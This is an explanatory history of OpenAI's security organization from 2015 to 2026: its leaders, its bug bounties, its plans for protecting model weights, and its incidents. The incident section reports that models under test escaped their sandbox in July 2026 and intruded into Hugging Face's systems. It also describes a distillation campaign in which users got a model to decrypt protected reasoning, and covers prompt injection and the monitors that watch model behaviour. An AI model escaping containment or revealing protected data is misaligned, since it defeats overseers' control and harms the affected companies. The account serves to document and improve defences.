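# The History of OpenAI's Security Organization, 2015 to 2026

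## Who has run security at OpenAI, and to whom they answered

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has a security organization that protects its systems, models, data, people and premises from theft, sabotage and spying. Its safety teams have a separate job, which is to study whether its models behave as they should. The company's announcements often mention safety and security together, and for some years the same executives oversaw both.

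Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman proposed the nonprofit form, Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Brad Lightcap, who joined as chief financial officer in 2018, remembered a small "sleepy nonprofit", according to Fortune (2025). In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3, a model that writes text, through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

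OpenAI had more to protect with each release. Its most valuable files are the model weights, the numerical values set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Source code also needs protection, especially when a company keeps many projects in one shared store, called a monorepo, because a single employee's login may then open all of them. OpenAI's products also brought in customer data. Competitors may be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Security staff also worry about insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. At most large companies, a chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for this work. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

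### One hire, then a department

Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security hire, while the company was preparing GPT-3 and its API, according to Storyboard18's (2026) report on the farewell note he posted in January 2026. OpenAI therefore hired its first security employee in the same year that it launched its first commercial product, about five years after its founding.

A search found no record of who looked after OpenAI's accounts, servers or unreleased models between 2015 and 2020, before Knight. Engineers at small laboratories commonly do such work alongside their own, and OpenAI's may have done so. The available evidence supports only the conclusion that the company had hired nobody specifically for it.

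Knight had trained as an electrical engineer and said he came to security "accidentally" on *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), a podcast from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF. While writing software for wireless networks, he found that many devices would accept recorded radio signals played back to them, and he took up security research at night and on weekends. He later co-founded a research company, Agitator, and said he had spent most of his career before OpenAI protecting institutions with similarly valuable research and technology.

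No source found records the appointment of a new security executive around the release of ChatGPT or GPT-4, which turned OpenAI from a laboratory with an experimental API into a mass-market company. The only sign of growth in these sources is the breadth of Knight's job. In June 2024 he told OpenSSF's listeners that he had built the security, privacy and IT programs, and that his "teams", in the plural, also researched how language models could help defenders. He invited applications and mentioned a grant program for outside researchers. *Matthew Knight*, Black Hat's speaker biography for its August 2024 security conference, also lists his responsibilities as security, IT and privacy.

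Having IT and privacy under the head of security is typical of a young company. One person then controls both employees' laptops and accounts and the rules for using them, which can make new controls quicker to introduce. The arrangement also makes it hard to estimate how many people worked on security itself, since some of Knight's staff must have been running ordinary office computing.

### The board's committee

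On 28 May 2024, OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also had seats, including Knight, the head of security. The committee had 90 days to evaluate and further develop the company's processes and safeguards.

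This committee was an odd choice to conduct the review, because the chief executive and the head of security were both members and some of the processes under review were their own. OpenAI said it would also consult two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had directed the National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee.

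OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee became an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman; Altman and the employees were no longer on the committee. Together with the full board, it received authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) restated this power the following February.

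On security itself, OpenAI said that it was pursuing three measures:

- more segmentation of internal information, so that employees see less of what their own work does not require;
- additional staff for the teams that watch over its systems around the clock;
- continued investment in the security of its research and product infrastructure.

OpenAI said new staff would "deepen" the teams, so round-the-clock operations of some kind already existed by then. It gave no number of posts, budget or deadline, so outsiders cannot check whether the hiring took place. The committee could delay a release, but the announcement does not mention any say in the security department's budget or in the choice of its head. Knight's successors could expect "regular engagement" with the committee, but they reported to someone else.

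The committee was still active in July 2026, when models being tested escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI put its review of the incident under the committee's oversight (OpenAI, 2026).

### Two people with one title

In late September 2024 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left, and Altman rearranged the senior staff. Knight became CISO. The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* quoted Altman as saying that Knight had "already served in this capacity for a long time". The press treated the change as a promotion, but by Altman's account it was closer to a new title for duties Knight already had.

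More importantly, Li (2024) reported that Knight would be one of six executives reporting directly to Altman, a group that included the heads of research and product. His earlier superior does not appear in any of the accounts found. He may have reported to Murati, the chief technology officer, but that is a guess based on the change coming with her exit.

Three weeks later, OpenAI added a second security executive at the same level, Dane Stuckey, who had spent more than ten years in senior security roles at the data analytics company Palantir, over six of them as CISO. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) described the new post as co-CISO, shared with Knight. In the statement reproduced in SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*, however, Stuckey was joining as CISO and would work alongside Knight, the "Head of Security". Neither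 account explains how the two divided their duties. The hire came a month after the committee's recommendations, but OpenAI did not publicly link the two, and recruiting an executive of that rank often takes longer than a month.

The sharing did not last. Most likely, Knight gave up the CISO's work during 2025 and the press went on using the better-known title. The program of Fordham University's 2025 conference *The Year of AI* describes him as formerly CISO and head of security, "who now serves as VP of security products", but Storyboard18 still called him vice president and CISO when he resigned on 26 January 2026. The program also gives the moderator of his session Knight's job title, apparently by mistake, but Knight's farewell note supports its description of him. He wrote that in recent years he had led security-focused product development and research, culminating in Aardvark, an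 OpenAI product that uses AI to strengthen software defences, and that with Aardvark launched the time felt right to go.

That would have left Stuckey as sole CISO. A search found no later appointment to the post and no source that names its holder in late 2026.

### From Altman to Brockman

It is unclear whether the head of security still reported directly to the chief executive after 2024. In 2025 Altman hired Fidji Simo, previously chief executive of the delivery company Instacart, to run much of the business side. A newsletter reproduced by Techyes lists the people each expected to manage. Altman's list has Brockman and the heads of research, hardware and safety. Simo's has the heads of finance, operations, product, engineering, marketing, policy, legal and human resources. Neither list has a head of security.

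Later reporting suggests that the CISO had not dropped a level by then. The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* (2026) reports that in late March 2026 Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centers. This implies that he had overseen security until then. Either the 2025 lists were incomplete, which is quite possible because the reporting lines were not yet final, or security reported to Altman through someone on them.

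The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that safety moved into the research organization under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and that security moved to Brockman's scaling organization, which builds the company's computing capacity. In April, Simo stepped back for health reasons and Brockman also took over the product organization, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

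Within about a month, the executive overseeing security had also become responsible for shipping products. Security specialists often object to such arrangements because a manager with a launch date has a reason to postpone controls that slow engineers down. But a security chief with no influence over engineering can write rules that nobody carries out. Brockman had the authority to order engineers to do the work, and OpenAI gave them an order of this kind in August 2026.

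### The engineers reassigned in August 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its own security. Brockman said in the Stratechery interview, published in September: "we actually took 25% of our production engineers and put them to securing ourselves." In November, a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cited one unnamed person as saying that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive over product development, had made the reassignment in August. Two people told Reuters that Sottiaux had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems.

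The share is well documented, but Sottiaux's part in it is somewhat less so. The relationship between Sottiaux's initiative and the CISO's department is unclear. Reuters did not report that Sottiaux had become CISO or had taken over the security team. Brockman ran both products and security by this time, so both reporting lines probably led to him, though this is not explicit in any of the coverage.

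Brockman described the work as a "proactive incident", meaning that the company gave its own weaknesses the same priority as an attack already under way. Engineers used Astra, OpenAI's newest model, to search the company's running services and source code for flaws an attacker could exploit, and then to help repair them. Brockman had already described the company's defensive work in an August essay. In *The Defender's Window*, he urged other organizations to act just as fast. OpenAI had reassigned engineers to security work before. Brockman told Stratechery that early in 2026 the company had assigned some of its best engineers to build a more secure sandbox from first principles.

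A search found no reliable figure for the size of the security organization in any year from 2020 to 2026. Neither Brockman nor Reuters defined "production engineers" or said how many there were. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that the company mobilized "250+ people" for a recent security sprint, a short, concentrated effort to find and fix flaws. Neither account connects this figure with the quarter of production engineers, so it can't be used to estimate that there were roughly 1,000 of them. The figure is also weak evidence of how many people work in security permanently, because it counts people called in for a sprint.

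It is also unclear how many of the reassigned engineers stayed. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI said it was planning its next internal sprint, this time with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral. The repeated sprints suggest that the company was relying on temporary help in addition to its permanent team, but they could equally mean that it had made such exercises routine.

### Protecting OpenAI and selling protection

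Much of what OpenAI announces as "security" concerns other people's systems. Knight's last job at OpenAI was in this area, as was Aardvark. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which offers outside organizations AI tools to protect their systems. By November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* (2026) had reported on Brockman's effort to move the company into the cybersecurity business.

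Counting OpenAI's security announcements would overstate the growth of the department that defends the company, because a new vice president for security products does not add protection for the model weights. The product work and the internal defence do share tools and, at the top, a manager. The models that searched OpenAI's own systems in the sprint are of the kind it offers to customers, and the company's published account of its "Defense Factory", an automated operation for finding and fixing its own vulnerabilities, also serves as an advertisement for the method. Because a successful sprint is good for sales, OpenAI has a motive both to do the internal work well and to describe it favourably.

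Brockman had considerable authority on the commercial side. The Information reported that in August, the month of the reassignment, he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending.

### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements identify security specialisms that do not appear in executive titles. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, an undated notice that was online in September 2026, seeks an engineer to detect threats from the company's own staff. These include abuse of access, theft of intellectual property and "novel risks emerging within AI infrastructure". The engineer would write and tune rules that flag suspicious behaviour, automate investigations, and supply evidence to human resources, the legal department and "peer investigative teams". The last phrase implies that OpenAI had more than one investigative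 team. Candidates need at least five years in detection or insider-risk work, and the base salary is $266,000 to $385,000, plus equity.

Insider-threat engineering was a narrow, well-paid specialty, whereas in 2020 Knight had handled all of security alone. OpenAI wanted its insider-threat engineers to watch researchers without getting much in their way. The notice lists "enabling researchers" among the security team's tenets, and it requires an ability to balance preventative controls against "user friction", the inconvenience that controls cause to colleagues.

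OpenAI was recruiting for this specialty by September 2026, but the team may have existed for years before that. The job notice is undated, and a search found no earlier advertisements to compare it with. The other specialties can also be dated only roughly. Privacy and IT existed by June 2024, and round-the-clock operations by September 2024.

A job advertisement shows that OpenAI had a vacancy, but not when or whether the company filled it. Titles and reporting lines are also limited evidence of how much authority the head of security had. OpenAI has had a CISO who reported to the chief executive and, later, a security team under its president. The department's budget and its head's decisions to stop projects or refuse researchers access would be better measures of authority, but no source found gives the budget in either period or an example of such a decision.

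## What OpenAI's own publications said about threats and defences

OpenAI has published far more about the attackers it expects than about the staff who are meant to stop them. Its charter, blog posts and policy papers from 2018 onwards describe who might misuse or steal its technology and how it planned to respond. They show the company's priorities and commitments, but are much weaker evidence that anyone built the promised controls or that the controls worked. OpenAI wrote them for customers, governments and recruits as well as security specialists, and it had good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker.

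### Misuse by the public, then flaws in products

OpenAI's earliest published statement about threats and defences came in its Charter of April 2018, two years before its first security hire. The company expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It named no attacker and mentioned no defence other than publishing less.

OpenAI put that idea into practice with GPT-2 in February 2019. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news stories, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages over nine months, ending with the full model in November. The attackers it feared were members of the public who downloaded the model, and it was trying to protect readers rather than its own property. The plan still depended on nobody copying the unreleased model files before November.

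In April 2023, five months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2023) opened a bug bounty to protect its systems and users. It ran the program with Bugcrowd, a company that handles bug reports for its clients. The threat was now flaws in OpenAI's products, a problem every software company faces, and OpenAI again named no particular attacker.

The Cybersecurity Grant Program, launched the same year, paid outside researchers to find defensive uses for AI, which would mostly benefit systems other than OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* put the program's size at $1 million. By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects. Their subjects included writing secure code and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

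*OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in AI credits. The face value of the credits is a thousand times the size of the grant program, but they can be spent only on OpenAI's own services. Providing those services costs the company less than the credits' face value and may win it customers.

### What OpenAI would pay for a bug

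In 2023 OpenAI's bug bounty offered rewards from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

At the start of November 2026, the maximum bug bounty payout rose again, to $172,000, which is 8.6 times the 2023 figure. The latest rise came entirely from bonuses. The top base award was still $100,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. To reach the maximum, a researcher would have to earn another 72% in bonuses, including a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme.

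The changes lower on the reward scale probably matter to more people. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT could now earn a base award of up to $30,000, less than a third of the advertised maximum.

Early awards were typically far smaller than the maximum. Just after the launch, Fortune (2023) found 14 accepted flaws on Bugcrowd's site, with an average payout of $1,287.50. Most researchers had received $200 to $300, and one had received $6,500. If the average covered all 14 flaws, OpenAI had paid about $18,000 in total, less than its maximum for a single report. The maximum indicates what OpenAI would pay for a rare and severe finding, but not whether it handles reports well. Some researchers later said that it disregarded theirs.

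### Six proposals for guarding the weights

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) focuses mainly on the theft of model weights. These are ordinary files, but they contain the product of all the data, algorithms and computing power that went into training. The company wrote that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" were pursuing AI. The phrase fits foreign intelligence services, though OpenAI named none.

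Model weights are harder to keep offline than some other valuable secrets, because a model is useful only while it is running. The organizations that hold the master keys behind secure websites can disconnect those keys from the internet and split each one into shares, so that several people are needed to use it. Cryptocurrency owners can do something similar with an offline "cold wallet". OpenAI needs its weights on servers that can receive requests from the internet to answer ChatGPT users, and on its researchers' infrastructure to develop new models. It therefore has to defend both sets of computers and every login that gives access to them. Encryption helps only up to a point, since a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

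OpenAI proposed six measures to add to standard security practice, and it acknowledged that they would take research and investment.

Trusted computing for AI chips would protect model weights from an intruder who had broken into a server or its storage. Each graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, would have its own cryptographic identity and could prove that it was genuine and unaltered. OpenAI could then encrypt the weights for particular GPUs and keep them encrypted until they reached one, so an intruder who copied the files from a disk would get only scrambled data. OpenAI acknowledged that the technology had only just reached the market for GPUs and that the versions for ordinary processors had already proved vulnerable. It would also do little to stop someone with the authority to run commands on an approved GPU.

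Network isolation defends against the next stage of a theft, getting the files out. OpenAI wanted its most sensitive systems to be able to work without a connection to the internet or any other untrusted network. It considered the usual term, "airgap", too vague, because someone still needs access to an isolated system to manage it.

Tenant isolation blocks one route of attack through the cloud providers that rent computing to AI companies. An attacker who controls one customer's account should not be able to reach weights stored in another's. OpenAI applied the same rule to the provider's own engineers and technicians, and to anyone who stole their credentials or recruited them.

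Data center security guards against attackers inside the building. OpenAI listed familiar precautions such as round-the-clock monitoring, a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, and rules that require two people for sensitive work. It also wanted research into remote "kill switches" that could cut off a data center or wipe its data during a break-in. Such a switch would need strong protection, because a saboteur who gained control of it could shut down the service without stealing anything.

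The proposed AI-specific audits would examine the companies that provide infrastructure to AI developers. They would not stop attacks directly, but they would be useful for exposing a supplier whose controls are weaker than its customers believe, before an attacker finds out. OpenAI mentioned third-party audits of its own security program only in passing.

AI for cyber defence is meant to detect intruders who hide among huge numbers of routine log entries. OpenAI said it was already using its models to analyse security records that human analysts could never have worked through.

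OpenAI wanted redundancy and continuing research in case an attacker defeated one of the other measures. Controls would overlap so that a single failure would not expose the weights, and researchers would keep looking for ways around all of them.

Much of this was only a proposal, and OpenAI could not have carried it out alone, since chipmakers and cloud providers would have to build some of the most important parts. A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described controls that the company already had. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists those for unreleased weights: approval by more than one person for access, private network links, limits on outgoing traffic, and detection methods that OpenAI kept secret. A system called AccessManager gave researchers only the permissions they needed, and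 only for a limited time. The June post is better evidence than the May proposals because employees would know if a control it described did not exist, though it still depends on OpenAI's word.

### Phishing, insiders and data centers abroad

The insider threats in OpenAI's May 2024 proposals were mostly people who worked in data centers or for cloud providers. By February 2025 OpenAI was reporting significant investment in "insider threat safeguards" for its research infrastructure and unreleased weights, which suggests that it was also concerned about its own staff.

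The next month, OpenAI predicted in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that its adversaries would become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across many fields. The post contains one concrete case, a recent spear-phishing campaign against employees. Spear phishing is sending messages to particular people to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. OpenAI said it had shared what it learned about such attackers' methods with other AI laboratories.

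OpenAI wanted to protect its users' data, its systems and its intellectual property. It had hired SpecterOps, a security firm, to continuously simulate attacks on its office, cloud and production systems, and it was using AI agents to help detect real attacks. It also had to defend AI agents that carry out tasks for users, because prompt injection could turn an agent against its user. The SpecterOps contract was a more specific commitment than most in these publications because it involved a named outside firm. OpenAI did not include any of the firm's findings, so readers could not tell how often the simulated attacks succeeded.

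In May 2025 OpenAI addressed the risks of putting its models in other countries in a two-page paper, *Our Approach to Security*. The paper is about OpenAI for Countries, a program to build AI infrastructure with foreign governments, and it lists insiders, the supply chain, physical attacks and advanced hacking as the dangers. OpenAI promised that no person or organization would gain access to its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval. The paper does not describe host governments as a threat, but the promise as worded would also cover their officials.

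OpenAI also promised to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it abroad, and accepted that some models might be too dangerous for some locations. These statements were partly meant for US officials, who would have needed reassurance that American technology would be safe overseas. The company said it was consulting those officials, including the ones in charge of export controls.

### The models' own hacking ability

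OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published in December 2025, counted the company's own users among possible attackers. OpenAI had tested its models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialized for programming, scored 76% in November.

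OpenAI said it would now plan as though every new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities. A model at that level can develop a working remote attack on a well-defended system through a zero-day, a flaw the defenders don't yet know about, or it can meaningfully help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial site.

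The caution was justified. OpenAI later said that its Astra model could "develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", as ITPro reported.

OpenAI's defences against misuse included training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, and reserving some abilities for vetted defenders. The company also mentioned dedicated programs for threat intelligence and insider risk. Monitoring works only while a model runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so a thief who ran stolen weights elsewhere would escape it, and could probably train the model to stop refusing. As the models became better at hacking, a theft of weights became more dangerous to people outside OpenAI, and the security organization's work began to matter even to those who had never used its products.

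OpenAI described two further threats in 2026. In its account of its Defense Factory, it warned of agents that run long hacking operations using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In October, three months after OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment, the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* listed AI systems that "act beyond their intended boundaries" as a risk alongside malicious people.

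### The distillation campaign of July 2026

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which reported an attack that required no stolen weights or break-in. The report is about "protected reasoning", the record a model produces as it works through a task, part of which OpenAI withholds from the user. This record is valuable for distillation because another developer can learn more from it than from the final answer alone.

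The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. This worked because the model could decrypt the reasoning and would do so for someone who wasn't supposed to see it. The attackers never broke the encryption or got into a database.

OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, according to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which would make any single account hard to pick out. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the operation. It banned accounts, tightened sign-up checks, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another.

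OpenAI had anticipated leaks of this general kind. In March it had opened a second bounty program, for safety and abuse problems, that covered model outputs revealing proprietary information about reasoning (OpenAI, 2026). Johnson wrote that outside researchers did not report a similar flaw until August, after the campaign was over.

OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, and said it did not know whether the rest was connected. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. The accusation is plausible given other reports, though none of them shows who was behind the July campaign. US security agencies described similar methods in an advisory on six named companies, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had accused Moonshot and two other companies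 of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. OpenAI had earlier told a US House committee that employees of DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had written code to collect model outputs for distillation, Just Security reported.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presented distillation as a matter of safety and national security. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attackers may do better because they can invent methods that the test did not include.

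To support its safety argument, OpenAI trained smaller models on programming and defensive security tasks. Models that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. This is good reason to believe that exact reasoning helps transfer dangerous skills, but it also gives OpenAI an equally good commercial reason to keep that reasoning from competitors.

O'Shei objected that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The new controls mainly make an existing restriction harder to get around, so the objection is really to hiding the reasoning at all. That objection is serious for customers who let agents work unsupervised.

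### The sprint with Cathedral

In the sprint that OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026, Cathedral's researchers would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. OpenAI's 2025 SpecterOps announcement had described outside specialists simulating attacks on its systems. The sprint would have outsiders attack with OpenAI's own models, whose misuse by others the company had come to fear.

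Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, praised OpenAI in the announcement for "setting an important example". He was speaking as a business partner about a sprint that OpenAI was still planning.

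## Security incidents and what changed after them

In OpenAI's best-documented early security failure, on 20 March 2023, a fault rather than an attacker caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline. The fault could also reveal the first message of someone else's new conversation if both people were using ChatGPT at about the same time.

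Later that week OpenAI reported that the bug might also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. It did not say how many people that was. Another user could have seen a subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number, but not the full number. OpenAI thought that very few people's details had actually reached a stranger. That required a subscriber to open a confirmation email sent to the wrong person, or to visit the subscription management page during the window.

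The bug was in redis-py, free software that OpenAI used to fetch account information from a cache, a fast temporary store. Requests and replies travelled in order along shared connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply was of the expected type, ChatGPT showed one customer's data to another. Outside developers maintained redis-py, but OpenAI triggered the problem at 1 a.m. that Monday with a server change that sharply increased cancellations.

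OpenAI notified the affected users. It added a check that cached data belongs to the person requesting it, searched its logs for misdirected messages, and improved its logging to detect a recurrence. The company announced no new post, team or reporting line with these engineering repairs. It opened its bug bounty the following month, but only the timing suggests a connection.

### The forum breach that OpenAI kept private

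Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker learned about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. The Star also ran the story, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

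Executives told employees about the theft at a company meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the story, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no danger to national security.

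The first reason is understandable, though it also suited the company. American laws on reporting breaches mostly concern personal information, so OpenAI probably had no duty to announce that someone had read its engineers' conversations. The second reason is weaker. Intrusions are hard to trace, and a hacker with no known ties to a government may still have some, or may sell what they find. The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to check, but it had to know about the theft first.

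None of the sources found link the breach to a change in the security organization. Knight told the Times that OpenAI had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT", which implies that the company did not regard the theft as a turning point. Some employees did see it as one, and the news made them wonder how seriously OpenAI took security. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board about it.

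In the same week as the Times story, an outside engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as plain text, which an intruder on the computer could have easily read. According to Fortune (2024), Apple's security requirements would have prevented this, but the app did not have to meet them because users downloaded it directly from OpenAI. OpenAI released a version that encrypted the conversations.

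Outsiders therefore learned of one problem because two people talked to a reporter, and of the other because an engineer looked at some files. A history of OpenAI's incidents can include only those that people detected and disclosed, so their number is a poor measure of how secure the company was. A year with few known incidents could reflect good defences or poor detection, and hiring more people to watch the systems might lengthen the list because they would notice more. The list also overrepresents leaks of customer data, which companies usually have to report to the people affected, relative to thefts of research, which they can often keep to themselves. For about 15 months after the staff meeting in April 2023, a public list would have included the ChatGPT bug but not the forum breach, even though only the breach involved theft.

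### Tighter access after the DeepSeek accusation

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security to prevent corporate espionage. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites several unnamed people close to the company who described stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The effort had begun in 2024, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that it accelerated after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to copy its models.

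McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI sharply limited who could see sensitive algorithms and who could discuss a project in shared spaces, under a policy called "information tenting". Fingerprint scanners controlled access to offices, and some proprietary technology moved to computers that were not connected to the internet. *OpenAI Tightens Security Measures Amid Espionage and DeepSeek Allegations*, published by a little-known site called The Day After AI, adds that any outside connection needed approval under a "deny-by-default" rule. It also reports that OpenAI had enlarged its security team, but not by how much.

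Most of these measures would do nothing to stop distillation, which requires no access to OpenAI's offices or internal files. DeepSeek's release probably persuaded executives that Chinese competitors were closer behind than they had thought, and that all of OpenAI's secrets needed better protection. That would explain why the accusation sped up the security work without determining which measures it included.

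OpenAI denied that it was responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The denial fits the Financial Times report, because distillation need not involve a breach. It would also fit a general worry about spies.

Information tenting closely resembles the segmentation of internal information that OpenAI had announced in September 2024, and the isolated computers resemble the network isolation it had proposed in May 2024. The newspaper's sources thus give some support, from outside OpenAI's own publications, to the view that the company was carrying out earlier plans. They do not reveal how many projects or computers the rules covered.

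Federal and California law limited the vetting. As the Times had noted in 2024, OpenAI could not legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Knight told the paper at the time that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this "comes with some risks".

### The breach at Mixpanel

On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's API customers, discovered that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a set of customer data. OpenAI's new office rules could not protect data it had passed to a supplier. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data. OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day and began notifying the customers involved.

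The data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, account IDs, and details of customers' browsers and operating systems. The attacker did not get passwords, payment details, API keys or conversation contents. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected. It warned those affected that criminals could use the information to write convincing phishing messages.

OpenAI's first public account of the breach mentioned only API users as victims. On 19 December it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had submitted requests to its help center or logged in to the API website. OpenAI said that it had notified everyone affected at the same time in November, so the addition did not mean that it had found new victims.

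OpenAI stressed that the Mixpanel incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". That was accurate, but OpenAI had chosen to send its customers' names and email addresses to Mixpanel, and companies usually don't need those to measure how people use a website.

OpenAI reviewed the Mixpanel breach and, in response, stopped using Mixpanel, expanded its security reviews of other suppliers, and said it was raising its requirements for all of them. The end of the contract is easy to verify, but the wider reviews are harder to assess because OpenAI did not name the new requirements or say who would enforce them.

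### Commitments after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models intruded on Hugging Face's systems during internal testing at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident.

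OpenAI made the organizational commitments in two documents in August. In the first, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and later confirmed that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

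OpenAI also promised to separate risky research more thoroughly from the internet and its other internal networks, reduce the permissions that staff and software hold permanently, and test these barriers continuously. The isolated computers it used in 2025 had evidently not covered all of its research.

The new alarm procedure may matter most to the security organization. Automated monitors check what models do during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

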